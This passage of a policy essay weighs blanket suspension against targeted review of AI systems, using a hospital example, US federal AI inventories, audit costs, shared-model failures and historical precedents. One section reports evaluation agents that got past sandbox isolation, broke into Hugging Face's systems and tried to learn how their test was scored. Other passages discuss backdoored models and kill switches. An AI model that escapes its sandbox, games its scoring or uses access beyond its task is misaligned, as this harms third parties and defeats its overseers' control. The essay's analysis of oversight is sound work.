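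A different kind of fault can justify suspending all ninety systems, such as a hidden instruction in the model that lets an attacker into the network through any running copy. Switching off half of the systems would not reduce the damage, because one running copy is enough. If the break-in would add more than 14,400 points a week to the ordinary harm, the service should stop all ninety at *p* = 5%. That threshold is four times the combined harm the minor systems would otherwise do, which is low for a fault that could close a hospital's network. As before, this assumes that the minor systems have enough access to let the attacker in.

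### Harm that outlasts the fault

The comparison so far assumes that harm ends when a system stops. Leaked records keep doing damage afterwards, so *h* has to include that later harm. Suppose each week that a faulty system runs causes 40 points of damage a week for several weeks afterwards. If the damage lasts longer than five weeks, a minor system's expected harm exceeds its benefit and the service should stop it.

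Arrow and Fisher described a gain from waiting that economists call quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that its owner can clear now or later. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable, for a value of 320, or clear it if it proves ordinary, for a value of 140 instead of 60.

The same method works for the letter-writing tool. Suppose the tool will be used for another year, for a total benefit of 520 points, and that if it is faulty it will leak records in its first week, causing a one-off loss of 6,000 points. The chance of a fault is still 5 per cent, so the expected loss is 300 points, and running the tool from today is worth 220 points on average. A manager who had to make a single, final decision today would leave it on. But if a reliable test is available next week, the service can keep the tool off until then and run it for the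 remaining fifty-one weeks only if it passes. This option is worth about 485 points on average.

The advantage shrinks with every week of delay. If the test is more than 28 weeks away, the service would do better to accept the risk and run the tool now. In a hundred-week queue, most of the minor systems will wait longer than that. Irreversible harm therefore strengthens the case for suspension much more for a system about to be checked than for one at the back of the queue. OECD makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. It also reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than valuing the forests properly. The equivalent for AI would be to get decent estimates of *h* and *b* before refining the theory.

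Expecting to learn more is an even weaker reason to act early when harm builds up gradually. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a substance whose damage depends on total exposure. People who expect better information may delay cutting back, because they will soon know whether it is necessary, or they may cut back now, because bad news could force a much larger cut later. Gollier and colleagues showed that better information leads to earlier precaution only if people's "prudence", roughly their tendency to save more when the future looks riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. They call this condition restrictive but plausible. A tool that slowly fills patients' files with small errors is closer to their case than one that leaks everything in a week.

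The calculation also changes if staff can discover a system's faults only while it is running. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing that a minor system is faulty, and switch it off when they do. The total for leaving the minor systems on during the hundred weeks then falls from about 7,500 points to about 1,300. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* makes a similar case for small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development, because they can expose harms while the damage is still limited. This argument is persuasive for letters and bookings, but it isn't sensible to wait for a leak to discover that a system can cause one.

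Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, which makes waiting look better than it would if people learned mainly from use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both learning that depends on use and learning that doesn't. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it may know more about the technology than the regulator does and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as news comes in. The firm can never scale back down, so the result applies to releasing a technology, not suspending it. For the health service, it supports bringing systems back in limited numbers and raising the limit as evidence accumulates, at least where the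 harm of switching on too many can't be undone.

A developer must also decide when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much an extra period of safety research reduces later risk with the risk the developer runs during that period. If the research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, doing it first is best. Postponing it can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, the developer may give up too much protection in the meantime.

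### Reviews that make mistakes

A real reviewer will pass some faulty systems and fail some sound ones. Doctors have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) handles it with two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the chance of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is useful only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

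For the health service, "treating" means stopping the system. Suppose a review catches 80 per cent of faults and wrongly fails 10 per cent of sound systems. A failed review multiplies the odds of a fault by 8 (80/10), and a pass multiplies them by 2/9 (20/90). Rearranging the earlier inequality shows that stopping is the better choice when the odds of a fault exceed *b*/(*h* − *b*). Dividing that figure by 8 and by 2/9 gives the two thresholds for each kind of system, ignoring the burden of the review itself.

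| Chance of a fault before the review | Critical system | Minor system |
|---|---|---|
| Run it without a review | Below 0.25% | Below 4% |
| Review it and act on the result | 0.25% to 8.4% | 4% to 60% |
| Stop it, and keep it off even if it passes | Above 8.4% | Above 60% |

If a critical system has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty before the check, a pass lowers that chance to about 1.2 per cent, and the service can switch the system on. If the initial chance had been 10 per cent, the same pass would have lowered it to 2.4 per cent, and the system should stay off until it passes a better test. A policy that ends every suspension after a passed check would release the system in this second case too.

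A minor system with a 5 per cent chance of a fault is barely worth reviewing. If it fails its review, that chance rises to about 30 per cent, just over the 25 per cent at which stopping it becomes worthwhile. If the reviewer wrongly failed more than about 13 per cent of sound systems, even a failed minor system would be worth running, so reviewing it would be a waste of time. The reviewer could then finish after the ten critical systems, in ten weeks instead of a hundred. Unreliable reviews therefore widen the difference in how the service should treat the two groups, which favours targeted review.

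Test errors also cause losses after the queue has cleared. At these error rates, the faulty systems that passed and the sound ones that failed would together lose the service about 230 points a week. Within thirty-seven weeks, these losses would exceed the total loss from the queue under a targeted review. At that point, the service would gain more from better tests than from a better rule for which systems to suspend.

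### Systems that people can't do without

The ten critical systems in the example are dangerous when faulty but easy to replace for a while, since each provides only 20 points of benefit a week. If the ward alarm would do the same 1,000 points of harm when faulty but saves 200 points a week by catching patients who deteriorate, stopping it is better only if *p* is above 20 per cent. At 5 per cent, each week the alarm waits for review adds 40 points to the total if it is running and 190 if it is off. Under a blanket suspension with reviews in random order, one such alarm would add about 9,600 points, compared with about 2,000 if it were left on.

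Smith's rule puts a running alarm ahead of the suspended critical systems, because 40 points a week is more than 19. So the service should leave the alarm on and check it first. If even a faulty alarm does more good than harm (*h* < *b*), the service should not switch it off without a replacement, however likely a fault is.

If extra nurses can do everything a properly working alarm does, the service can switch the alarm off without losing any of the 200 points, and its only cost is the nurses. It should switch the alarm off when the nurses cost less than the alarm's expected harm, which is 50 points a week at *p* = 5%. The alarm's usefulness no longer affects the decision, because patients are protected either way.

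Without nurses, reviewing the alarm is worthwhile only if someone can repair the faults found. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a related idea on answers written by language models. They ranked answers for human review by risk alone, and then by risk multiplied by how easily a reviewer could correct the mistake and how much it mattered. The top 144 of 720 answers included almost the same number of wrong ones under both rankings. But about 102 of those chosen by the combined score could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 43 chosen by risk alone. The researchers, who work for a company, planted the errors themselves and decided which types were correctable, so the size of the gap means little outside their test. The combined score also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often the hardest to correct.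 A health service that ranked its systems this way might keep postponing the alarm's review because nobody had arranged for a repair, so it should ask the vendor for an engineer before the review begins.

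## Whether a system's role can be known and limits the harm it can do

Targeted review depends on labelling systems by role. If the hospital stops only the five tools that influence treatment, someone must have identified the right five, and the other thirty-five must be unable to do serious harm whatever is wrong with them. The US government has tried such labelling on a large scale in M-25-21, where it told agencies to label their own uses of AI and to stop, by 3 April 2026, any high-impact use that lacked the required safeguards.

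### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked 28 agencies how they had complied and reported very uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the rule doesn't apply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

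Some agencies instead changed a system's label from high-impact to not high-impact. The Energy Department did this for two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it for a records management system. The EPA's one remaining high-impact use in operation had not yet met all the requirements. Five large departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services (HHS) and Homeland Security, had published no update and did not reply.

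Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Energy Department had one for a document-search tool, which didn't need it because the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact. An agency that waives a requirement for a high-impact use has to report this to OMB, so relabelling the use as not high-impact is a less visible way to avoid the requirement.

A completed form is also weak evidence that anyone did the work behind it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reviewed five high-impact AI uses that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose its cases. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*, two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests, although staff said they had run checks. Under M-25-21, the IRS should have stopped the two unassessed uses in April, but it instead agreed to finish the assessments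 by November.

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard records it had previously filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate reader back to the pilot stage, which exempts it from the minimum practices, although the inventory lists it as operational since September 2025. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

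### Corrections and escapes

Any of these changes could be right. An assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone, so the Energy Department may have been too cautious the first time. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reports that the department had a working group and a checklist for deciding which uses were high-impact. But the agency chooses the label, and relabelling also spares it a good deal of work. An outsider who sees only the changed words in a spreadsheet cannot tell whether the agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding that work, though other evidence can help.

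| What to look at | Suggests a correction | Suggests an escape |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | It lost a function, or the first label misread the definition | Only its description changed |
| The stated reason | It says what else officials base the decision on | It repeats the wording of the rule |
| Earlier safeguard records | They stay public | They disappear |
| Logs of use | Officials open the file and often depart from the output | Officials accept nearly every output within seconds |
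| Other labels at the agency | Some go up and some go down | Nearly all go down, close to a deadline |

On this evidence, the travellers' identity tool looks more like an attempt to avoid safeguards than any other entry in Homeland Security's July inventory does. The department gave a better explanation for a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that officers use it as an advanced search and don't base decisions mainly on its output. It also moved a Transportation Security Administration screening aid to a stricter category, which an agency that only wanted to avoid safeguards probably wouldn't have done.

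In 2024, HHS listed a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which ones staff should handle first. Its 2025 inventory has a very similar entry, under another name, for a tool that extracts facts from the reports and checks whether the forms are complete. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* notes that the new entry doesn't mention priorities, and HHS decided the use was not high-impact. That label may well be right if HHS removed the ranking function. But if HHS removed only the sentence about ranking, a system without the required checks may still be setting the order in which staff read reports about children.

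The best evidence would come from an experiment in which officials decided a random sample of cases without the tool and the agency measured how often the outcomes differed from those of similar cases decided with it. If they hardly differed, the tool's role could reasonably be called minor. The public inventories contain much less information. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that an entry's description is typically one sentence long.

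Comparing inventories from different years shows roughly which way labels move. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both 2024 and 2025. Of those with the older high-risk labels, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it, while only eight uses gained one. But OMB had changed the test between the two inventories. The old test covered systems that "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and more than half of the downgrades cited the new principal-basis test. Some agencies were therefore correctly applying a looser rule.

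### How bad the labels are

In the worked comparison, stopping the minor systems as well became worthwhile once about 21 per cent of them were really critical. The share across the federal inventories as a whole appears to be lower. They list about 3,600 uses, and GovExec (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. Agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Even if all 110 decisions were wrong, those uses would make up only 3.5 per cent of the uses outside the high-impact group.

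Errors may be concentrated in particular agencies, however. HHS labelled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 23 per cent at Homeland Security and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. If HHS had the same share as Homeland Security, nearly 23 per cent of the uses it did not label high-impact would be mislabelled, just over the threshold. Nobody outside HHS can know whether it does, and the threshold itself came from invented numbers. Still, a reviewer could reasonably trust one department's labels and be suspicious of another's.

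This calculation also leaves out any system missing from an inventory. In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS had not listed several AI tools it had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Such an omission is worse than a wrong label, because a reviewer can question a label but won't think to look for an unlisted tool.

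### When staff stop reading

A label that was assigned honestly can also become wrong later. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which guides federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), this applies on the condition that an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the work. The decision then rests on the official's own reasoning.

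Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that an AI system's summary of a candidate and its recommendation will probably still affect the decision a good deal. OPM's condition is sensible if officials read the applications, but, as with the benefits office's assistant, whether they do depends on how busy they are.

Some agencies now have fewer staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a person in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. He was talking about AI agents in general, not hiring, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection defended human review at the same event. Still, if similar cuts reached a hiring office, its staff might start relying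 on the summaries alone, and probably nobody would think to update the label.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be much easier to determine whether an AI system is part of the decision process at all. Her test doesn't depend on how carefully officials read, so it would still work when they are busy. But it would also cover many harmless tools, and a targeted review that included them all would start to resemble a blanket one.

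### A test that reached real systems

Even an accurate label doesn't help if a system can do harm that its role doesn't suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents built on those models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI (2026) described the breach as a security incident "during model evaluation".

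A reviewer sorting OpenAI's systems by role that month might well have put these agents near the bottom of the list. They had no customers and made no decisions about anyone, and their role was to take a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, another research group, later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On both accounts, the agents were still working on the test when they entered another company's servers. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack.

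Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its test environments were leaking. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so they could add little on that point. Because the models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and their task was to attack software, the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary commercial assistant would do something similar.

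There is good reason to count a system's reach as part of its role, because the actual reach can be much wider than the designers intended. If a hospital's letter-writing tool runs with a password that also opens the pharmacy's records, the hospital can't find this out by asking staff what they use the tool for. Someone has to examine the tool's accounts and network connections, then try to use the tool to reach things it shouldn't have access to.

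### Whether access limits can hold

Supporters of targeted review can reply that better limits on access would hold a system to its role. The letter-writing tool couldn't open the pharmacy's records, even if a hidden fault led it to try. Several large and mid-sized US banks have taken this approach since the Hugging Face incident. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times, citing unnamed banking and industry sources, reported that banks were separating their own AI agents from critical systems and from the passwords and activity records that an agent could misuse or alter. They were also giving agents narrower credentials, limiting how long each could work and how much it could do, and keeping test environments apart from daily banking.

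The banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had started. Because switching off an agent can interrupt its work, they are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. These backups also make the agents less critical. Banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did, and whether a person approved it. These records could settle some of the disputes over federal labels, since they show what a system does in practice.

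But OpenAI's test environment also limited access, and it failed. Software barriers may have flaws, and a model that is better at finding flaws is more likely to get through. A bank that tests its barriers against this year's model therefore learns little about whether they will stop next year's. The report says that no bank has had such an incident, but this is only mildly reassuring because the banks' agents process loans and payments, and nobody assigns them to break into systems. The report also gives no results from any attempt to defeat the new controls.

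Limits work best for tools that need very little access. The hospital could put a separate program between the letter-writing tool and the patients' records that passes on only a name, an address and an appointment time. A faulty model could then write a wrong or offensive letter, or leak those three facts, but it would never receive the rest of a patient's file. Limits reduce the risk much less for the network tool, whose job is to change settings across the hospital. The hospital can limit which settings the tool may change and require a technician to approve the rest, but if the limits were strict enough to make the tool harmless, it couldn't do its job. The work assigned to tools like this is nearly as broad as what they can affect, and the hospital should treat them as critical even if nothing has ever gone wrong.

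Rojas wants his department's agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and would let them run unattended only on well-analysed and continuously monitored networks. That condition is reasonable, but when agents run unattended, the access limits replace the human reviewer instead of backing one up, so the department would need much stronger evidence that the limits work.

### One model under many products

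Limits on each tool also don't prevent many tools from failing together. If the hospital's shared model misreads a certain kind of date, every tool that relies on it for dates may do the same. A faulty update from the model's developer may reach every product on the same day. Someone who finds a way to mislead the model in one product can try it on the others. As in the worked comparison, minor tools that fail together can do more harm than one would expect from their separate roles.

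The US government has this kind of exposure. An OMB official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major AI chatbot in 2025. The agencies' inventories may list hundreds of separate uses, many of which could depend on the same few models.

Economists and computer scientists call this dependence algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that even when every organisation has good reason to choose the same scoring system, society can end up worse off than if they had used separate, less accurate judges. The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers, and several studies have tested how much independence that provides.

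Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement and sharing a basic architecture about 8, so neither accounts for most of it. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

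Those baselines probably make the link look stronger than it is. Question writers choose tempting wrong answers, so even two strangers would make the same mistakes more often than chance. It is harder to explain this way why better models share more mistakes, and that pattern is more worrying because a hospital will want a good model as its backup.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor matches whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down, so the gap between the two figures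 overstates the harm from shared mistakes.

Studies of forecasting have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some correlation is inevitable here too, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

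The link is clearer when the model is literally the same. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents built on one model trade on the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents on the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among *N* forecasters into the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

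*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For ten agents with a correlation of 0.68, that comes to about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, so the other nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy. The correlation was higher for agents on a Mistral model (0.83) than for agents on a Llama model (0.59).

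A software backup can fail because it makes the same mistakes as the program it backs up. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, as versions by separate human programmers had in a well-known 1980s experiment. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The vote still improved reliability, so using several models is better than using one.

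These studies compared systems on the same task. The hospital uses one model for forty different tasks, and a mistake in reading drug charts may have no effect on booking rooms. The correlations therefore don't measure the chance that a fault in one tool will show up in another. They apply most directly where the hospital uses one AI system to check or replace another, as when it falls back on a second model to watch for deteriorating patients. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models inflated the scores of those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

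Moving some of the hospital's tools to another developer's model would protect against some faults more than others. A hidden instruction or a bad update will usually affect one model, so the tools that moved would be safe from it unless the two models had a common origin. But both models may well misread the same unusual cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting developers or model families can overstate how independent a set of models is, and recommends measuring the models' behavior and checking the results against real failures. The hospital could run both models on records of past patients with known outcomes and count the deteriorating patients whom both miss. It may find a pair that rarely miss the same patients, because models with equal overall accuracy can disagree a good deal about individuals.

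## How suspension and review use up the capacity to verify

To run two models on past patients' records and compare what they miss, the hospital needs someone who can assemble the records, get access to both models and judge the results. The hospital's verification capacity is the people, access, methods and time it has for this kind of work. A blanket suspension and a targeted review both use up much of this capacity, in different ways.

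### What one check consumes

The most detailed published estimates of time and cost are for audits of the leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate both for each of their four levels of assurance, but warn that the costs are loose guesses.

| Level of assurance | Time | Who does it | What they can see | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One organisation or a small team | Several versions of the model, through queries, and some internal papers | $300,000–600,000 |
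| Moderate | Several months or more | Accredited auditors, with specialists if needed | Parts of the model's internals, safety documents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Several accredited auditors | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Independent teams, probably with government help | Everything, including surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | Several million dollars a year |

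The effort rises because auditors take less on trust. At the moderate level, for example, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the limited level was achievable immediately, and didn't expect the high level until early 2027 at the earliest.

Nobody would spend $300,000 to check a letter-writing tool. But the hospital can't learn from its own tests how the developer trained the model or what the developer's tests found, so a cheap check of the tool often relies on an expensive check of the model.

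An urgent check can be expensive too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions about the incident. They had planned to stay two days, but went back twice to run more experiments and study fuller data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company provided free, to analyse some 1,300 very long transcripts. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

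Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was. When the auditors measured how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. But when a dishonest developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. When the auditors tried to detect lies by large language models, access to one internal layer was crucial, and more queries and computing power helped modestly.

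A vendor that wants to keep its model secret could therefore offer the hospital's checkers more queries for a bias test. The extra queries help much less if the checkers suspect the vendor of tampering with the answers. The number of queries needed to make up for the secrecy may be different for commercial products, since the first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

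A check also takes the time of people who aren't auditors. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes interviews with each group involved in a system, a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, and a scored comparison with good practice. At the hospital, that could mean taking nurses off the ward to explain how they use the alarm. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down their question, methods and required evidence before testing begins, which also takes time.

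A hurried team can run fewer or smaller tests if it limits its conclusions to what it assessed, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends for auditors. If the team has time to test the ward alarm only on adults, the hospital should restore it only for adults.

If vendors update each of the forty tools four times a year, and each update calls for another two-day check, the team would need 320 working days a year but has only about 220. Under a strict blanket policy that stopped every tool after every update, the team would never catch up, and some tools would always be off. Rechecking only the five tools that influence treatment would take 40 days. The team could do shorter checks after small updates, but someone would first have to establish that an update was small.

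### Everyone applies at once

A blanket suspension also creates all the demand for verification on the same day. Suppose a health ministry stops forty tools in each of thirty hospital groups and has ten teams to check them. It receives 1,200 applications for release, and at two days each, these will keep the teams busy for forty-eight weeks. Many applications will concern the same product, so one good test of the shared model could help them all. But a finding covers only a stated use, so each hospital would still need some checks of its own.

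Requests for exemptions arrive even sooner. To judge one, a reviewer has to ask how dangerous the tool is, what happens without it and whether the proposed safeguards would work. A full review asks most of the same questions, but here the reviewer has to answer them faster and with less evidence. A hospital loses little by asking, so it may request an exemption for every tool it finds useful. If the ministry receives 600 requests and each takes half a day, the ten teams will spend six weeks on them before they start any full reviews.

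The applications that arrive first, or that officials hear most about, may not concern the most dangerous tools. A large vendor losing sales can hire consultants to prepare its application and lobbyists to call the minister, while the maker of a ward alarm may be a small firm with neither. Officials who want to show progress also have a reason to clear easy cases first. This is a prediction from people's incentives, not a finding about AI. As the worked comparison showed, a badly ordered queue can do more harm than the wrong decision about what to suspend.

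The ministry could prevent this by ranking the tools before it accepts applications. To rank them, it would have to find out what each tool does, which is the main burden of targeted review.

### What sorting costs

A targeted review doesn't fully check most systems, but somebody has to list them, find out what they do, classify them, hear objections and watch the ones left running. Suppose classifying a system takes *c* days, a full check takes *r* days, and a share *s* of the systems turn out to need the full check. For each system on the list, the review then takes *c* + *s* × *r* days on average, and checking everything takes *r*. Sorting therefore saves effort only if

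*c* < (1 − *s*) × *r*

At the hospital, *s* is one in eight and *r* is two days, so sorting saves effort if it takes less than 1.75 days per tool. Filling in a form takes an hour per tool. Interviewing staff, reading logs and testing what the tool can reach might take a day, and the whole review would then take 50 days instead of 80. If the team also spends a day a year monitoring each of the thirty-five unchecked tools, it will use up the 30 days it saved within the first year. A blanket policy would also require this monitoring once the hospital restored the tools.

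Resolving disputes takes still more effort. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority to settle arguments over access to information, and a panel of other evaluators to re-examine contested findings. Both safeguards are sensible, but the panel would draw on the same few experts as the original checks.

### Old drugs that stayed on sale

The United States faced a similar choice over medicines. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects around the world, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. About 4,000 of them were still on the market, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, and they stayed there during the review.

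In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, which assembled thirty panels of six experts. The panels assessed 16,000 approved uses and found only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. According to the 1972 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman*, the academy delivered 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969, or about 157 a month.

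The FDA took far longer to act on them. By December 1970 it had evaluated and published 1,188 reports, an average of about 34 a month, and 814 were still waiting in February 1972. When the FDA judged a drug less than effective, it gave the maker up to a year to find better evidence and let sales continue. Some makers who requested a hearing were still waiting for a date eighteen months later. Others missed the deadline for requesting one, and the FDA left their drugs on sale. The judge concluded that the court should set the agency a deadline.

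The FDA had finished 98 per cent of the review by 1984 and found about a third of the drugs ineffective. A few cases remain open, including one on amphetamines. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* confirms that the drugs in these cases may stay on the market in the meantime.

Supporters of suspension can reasonably argue that the makers would have found their evidence much faster if they had been barred from selling their drugs. But a blanket suspension would also have taken the two-thirds of drugs that worked off the market. The panels worked quickly, which suggests that an authority planning to review AI systems should worry at least as much about who will hear appeals as about who will run tests.

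The comparison understates the risk of leaving AI systems on. The FDA had already accepted the old drugs as safe, whereas an unverified AI system may never have been checked for anything. A pill also keeps the same ingredients, so the panels' judgments stayed valid during the long wait, but an AI tool could change enough before the hearing to make a judgment about it out of date.

### Medical devices and the 2024 deadline

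Under medical device rules the EU adopted in 2017, old certificates would lapse by 26 May 2024, and manufacturers would need new ones to keep selling. "Notified bodies", independent organisations that governments authorise and manufacturers pay, check the devices and issue the certificates.

By October 2022 the notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications and issued just under 2,000 certificates. Around 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline, about four-fifths of them in the last five months. Thirty-six notified bodies existed at about that time, and twenty-six more organisations had applied to become one.

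Team-NB (2023), an association of notified bodies, wrote that it was already evident by the end of 2021 that notified bodies couldn't recertify every device in time, and that severe shortages threatened patients. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines. The amendment, as published by EU Monitor, describes the notified bodies' capacity as "still not sufficient", but also attributes the problem to manufacturers, especially small ones, that weren't ready to show that they complied. More inspectors would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

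The original rule would have removed every uncertified device from sale. The extension kept them on sale and gave higher-risk devices earlier deadlines. Pacemakers and other higher-risk devices have until 31 December 2027, according to the UK government's *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period*. Medium- and lower-risk devices, such as syringes and reusable surgical instruments, have until December 2028, as EUbusiness reported when the Commission proposed the change.

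Of the historical cases, this is the closest to a blanket suspension of AI, but it differs in two ways. The devices had passed an assessment under the old rules, so officials had some reason to trust them for a few more years. The EU also granted the extra time only to devices whose design and purpose didn't change significantly, whereas freezing an AI system for four years could leave it with known security holes. But an evaluator can rerun an automated test on a new version of an AI system within hours, faster than anyone can recheck a pacemaker.

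### The year-2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, US agencies had a fixed deadline to repair their systems and more of them than they could repair at once. The Office of Management and Budget had the twenty-four largest agencies identify their "mission-critical" systems and concentrate on those, while all their systems kept running.

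In May 1997 the agencies reported that 21 per cent of their mission-critical systems were ready. The figure reached 92 per cent by the government's target date of 31 March 1999 and more than 99 per cent by the end of that year. The federal government spent more than $8 billion on the repairs.

The agencies were still revising their list of mission-critical systems long after they had begun sorting. It shrank from about 8,600 systems in late 1997 to about 6,400 in early 1999, as they retired, merged or reclassified systems. An outsider would have found it hard to tell a sensible reclassification from a convenient one, as with the labels in today's AI inventories. Reports that systems were ready also needed checking. In 1998 the Defense Department's inspector general estimated that officials had certified only about a quarter of the roughly 430 systems that the department had reported as ready.

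The year-2000 repairs show that ordering work by criticality can succeed on a very large scale, but the task was much easier than verifying AI because people knew what the fault was and when it would occur. A tester could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and see what happened. No such test exists for a model with an unknown fault, and a hospital that rents a model can't open it up and repair it.

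### A postponed deadline and a shortage of staff

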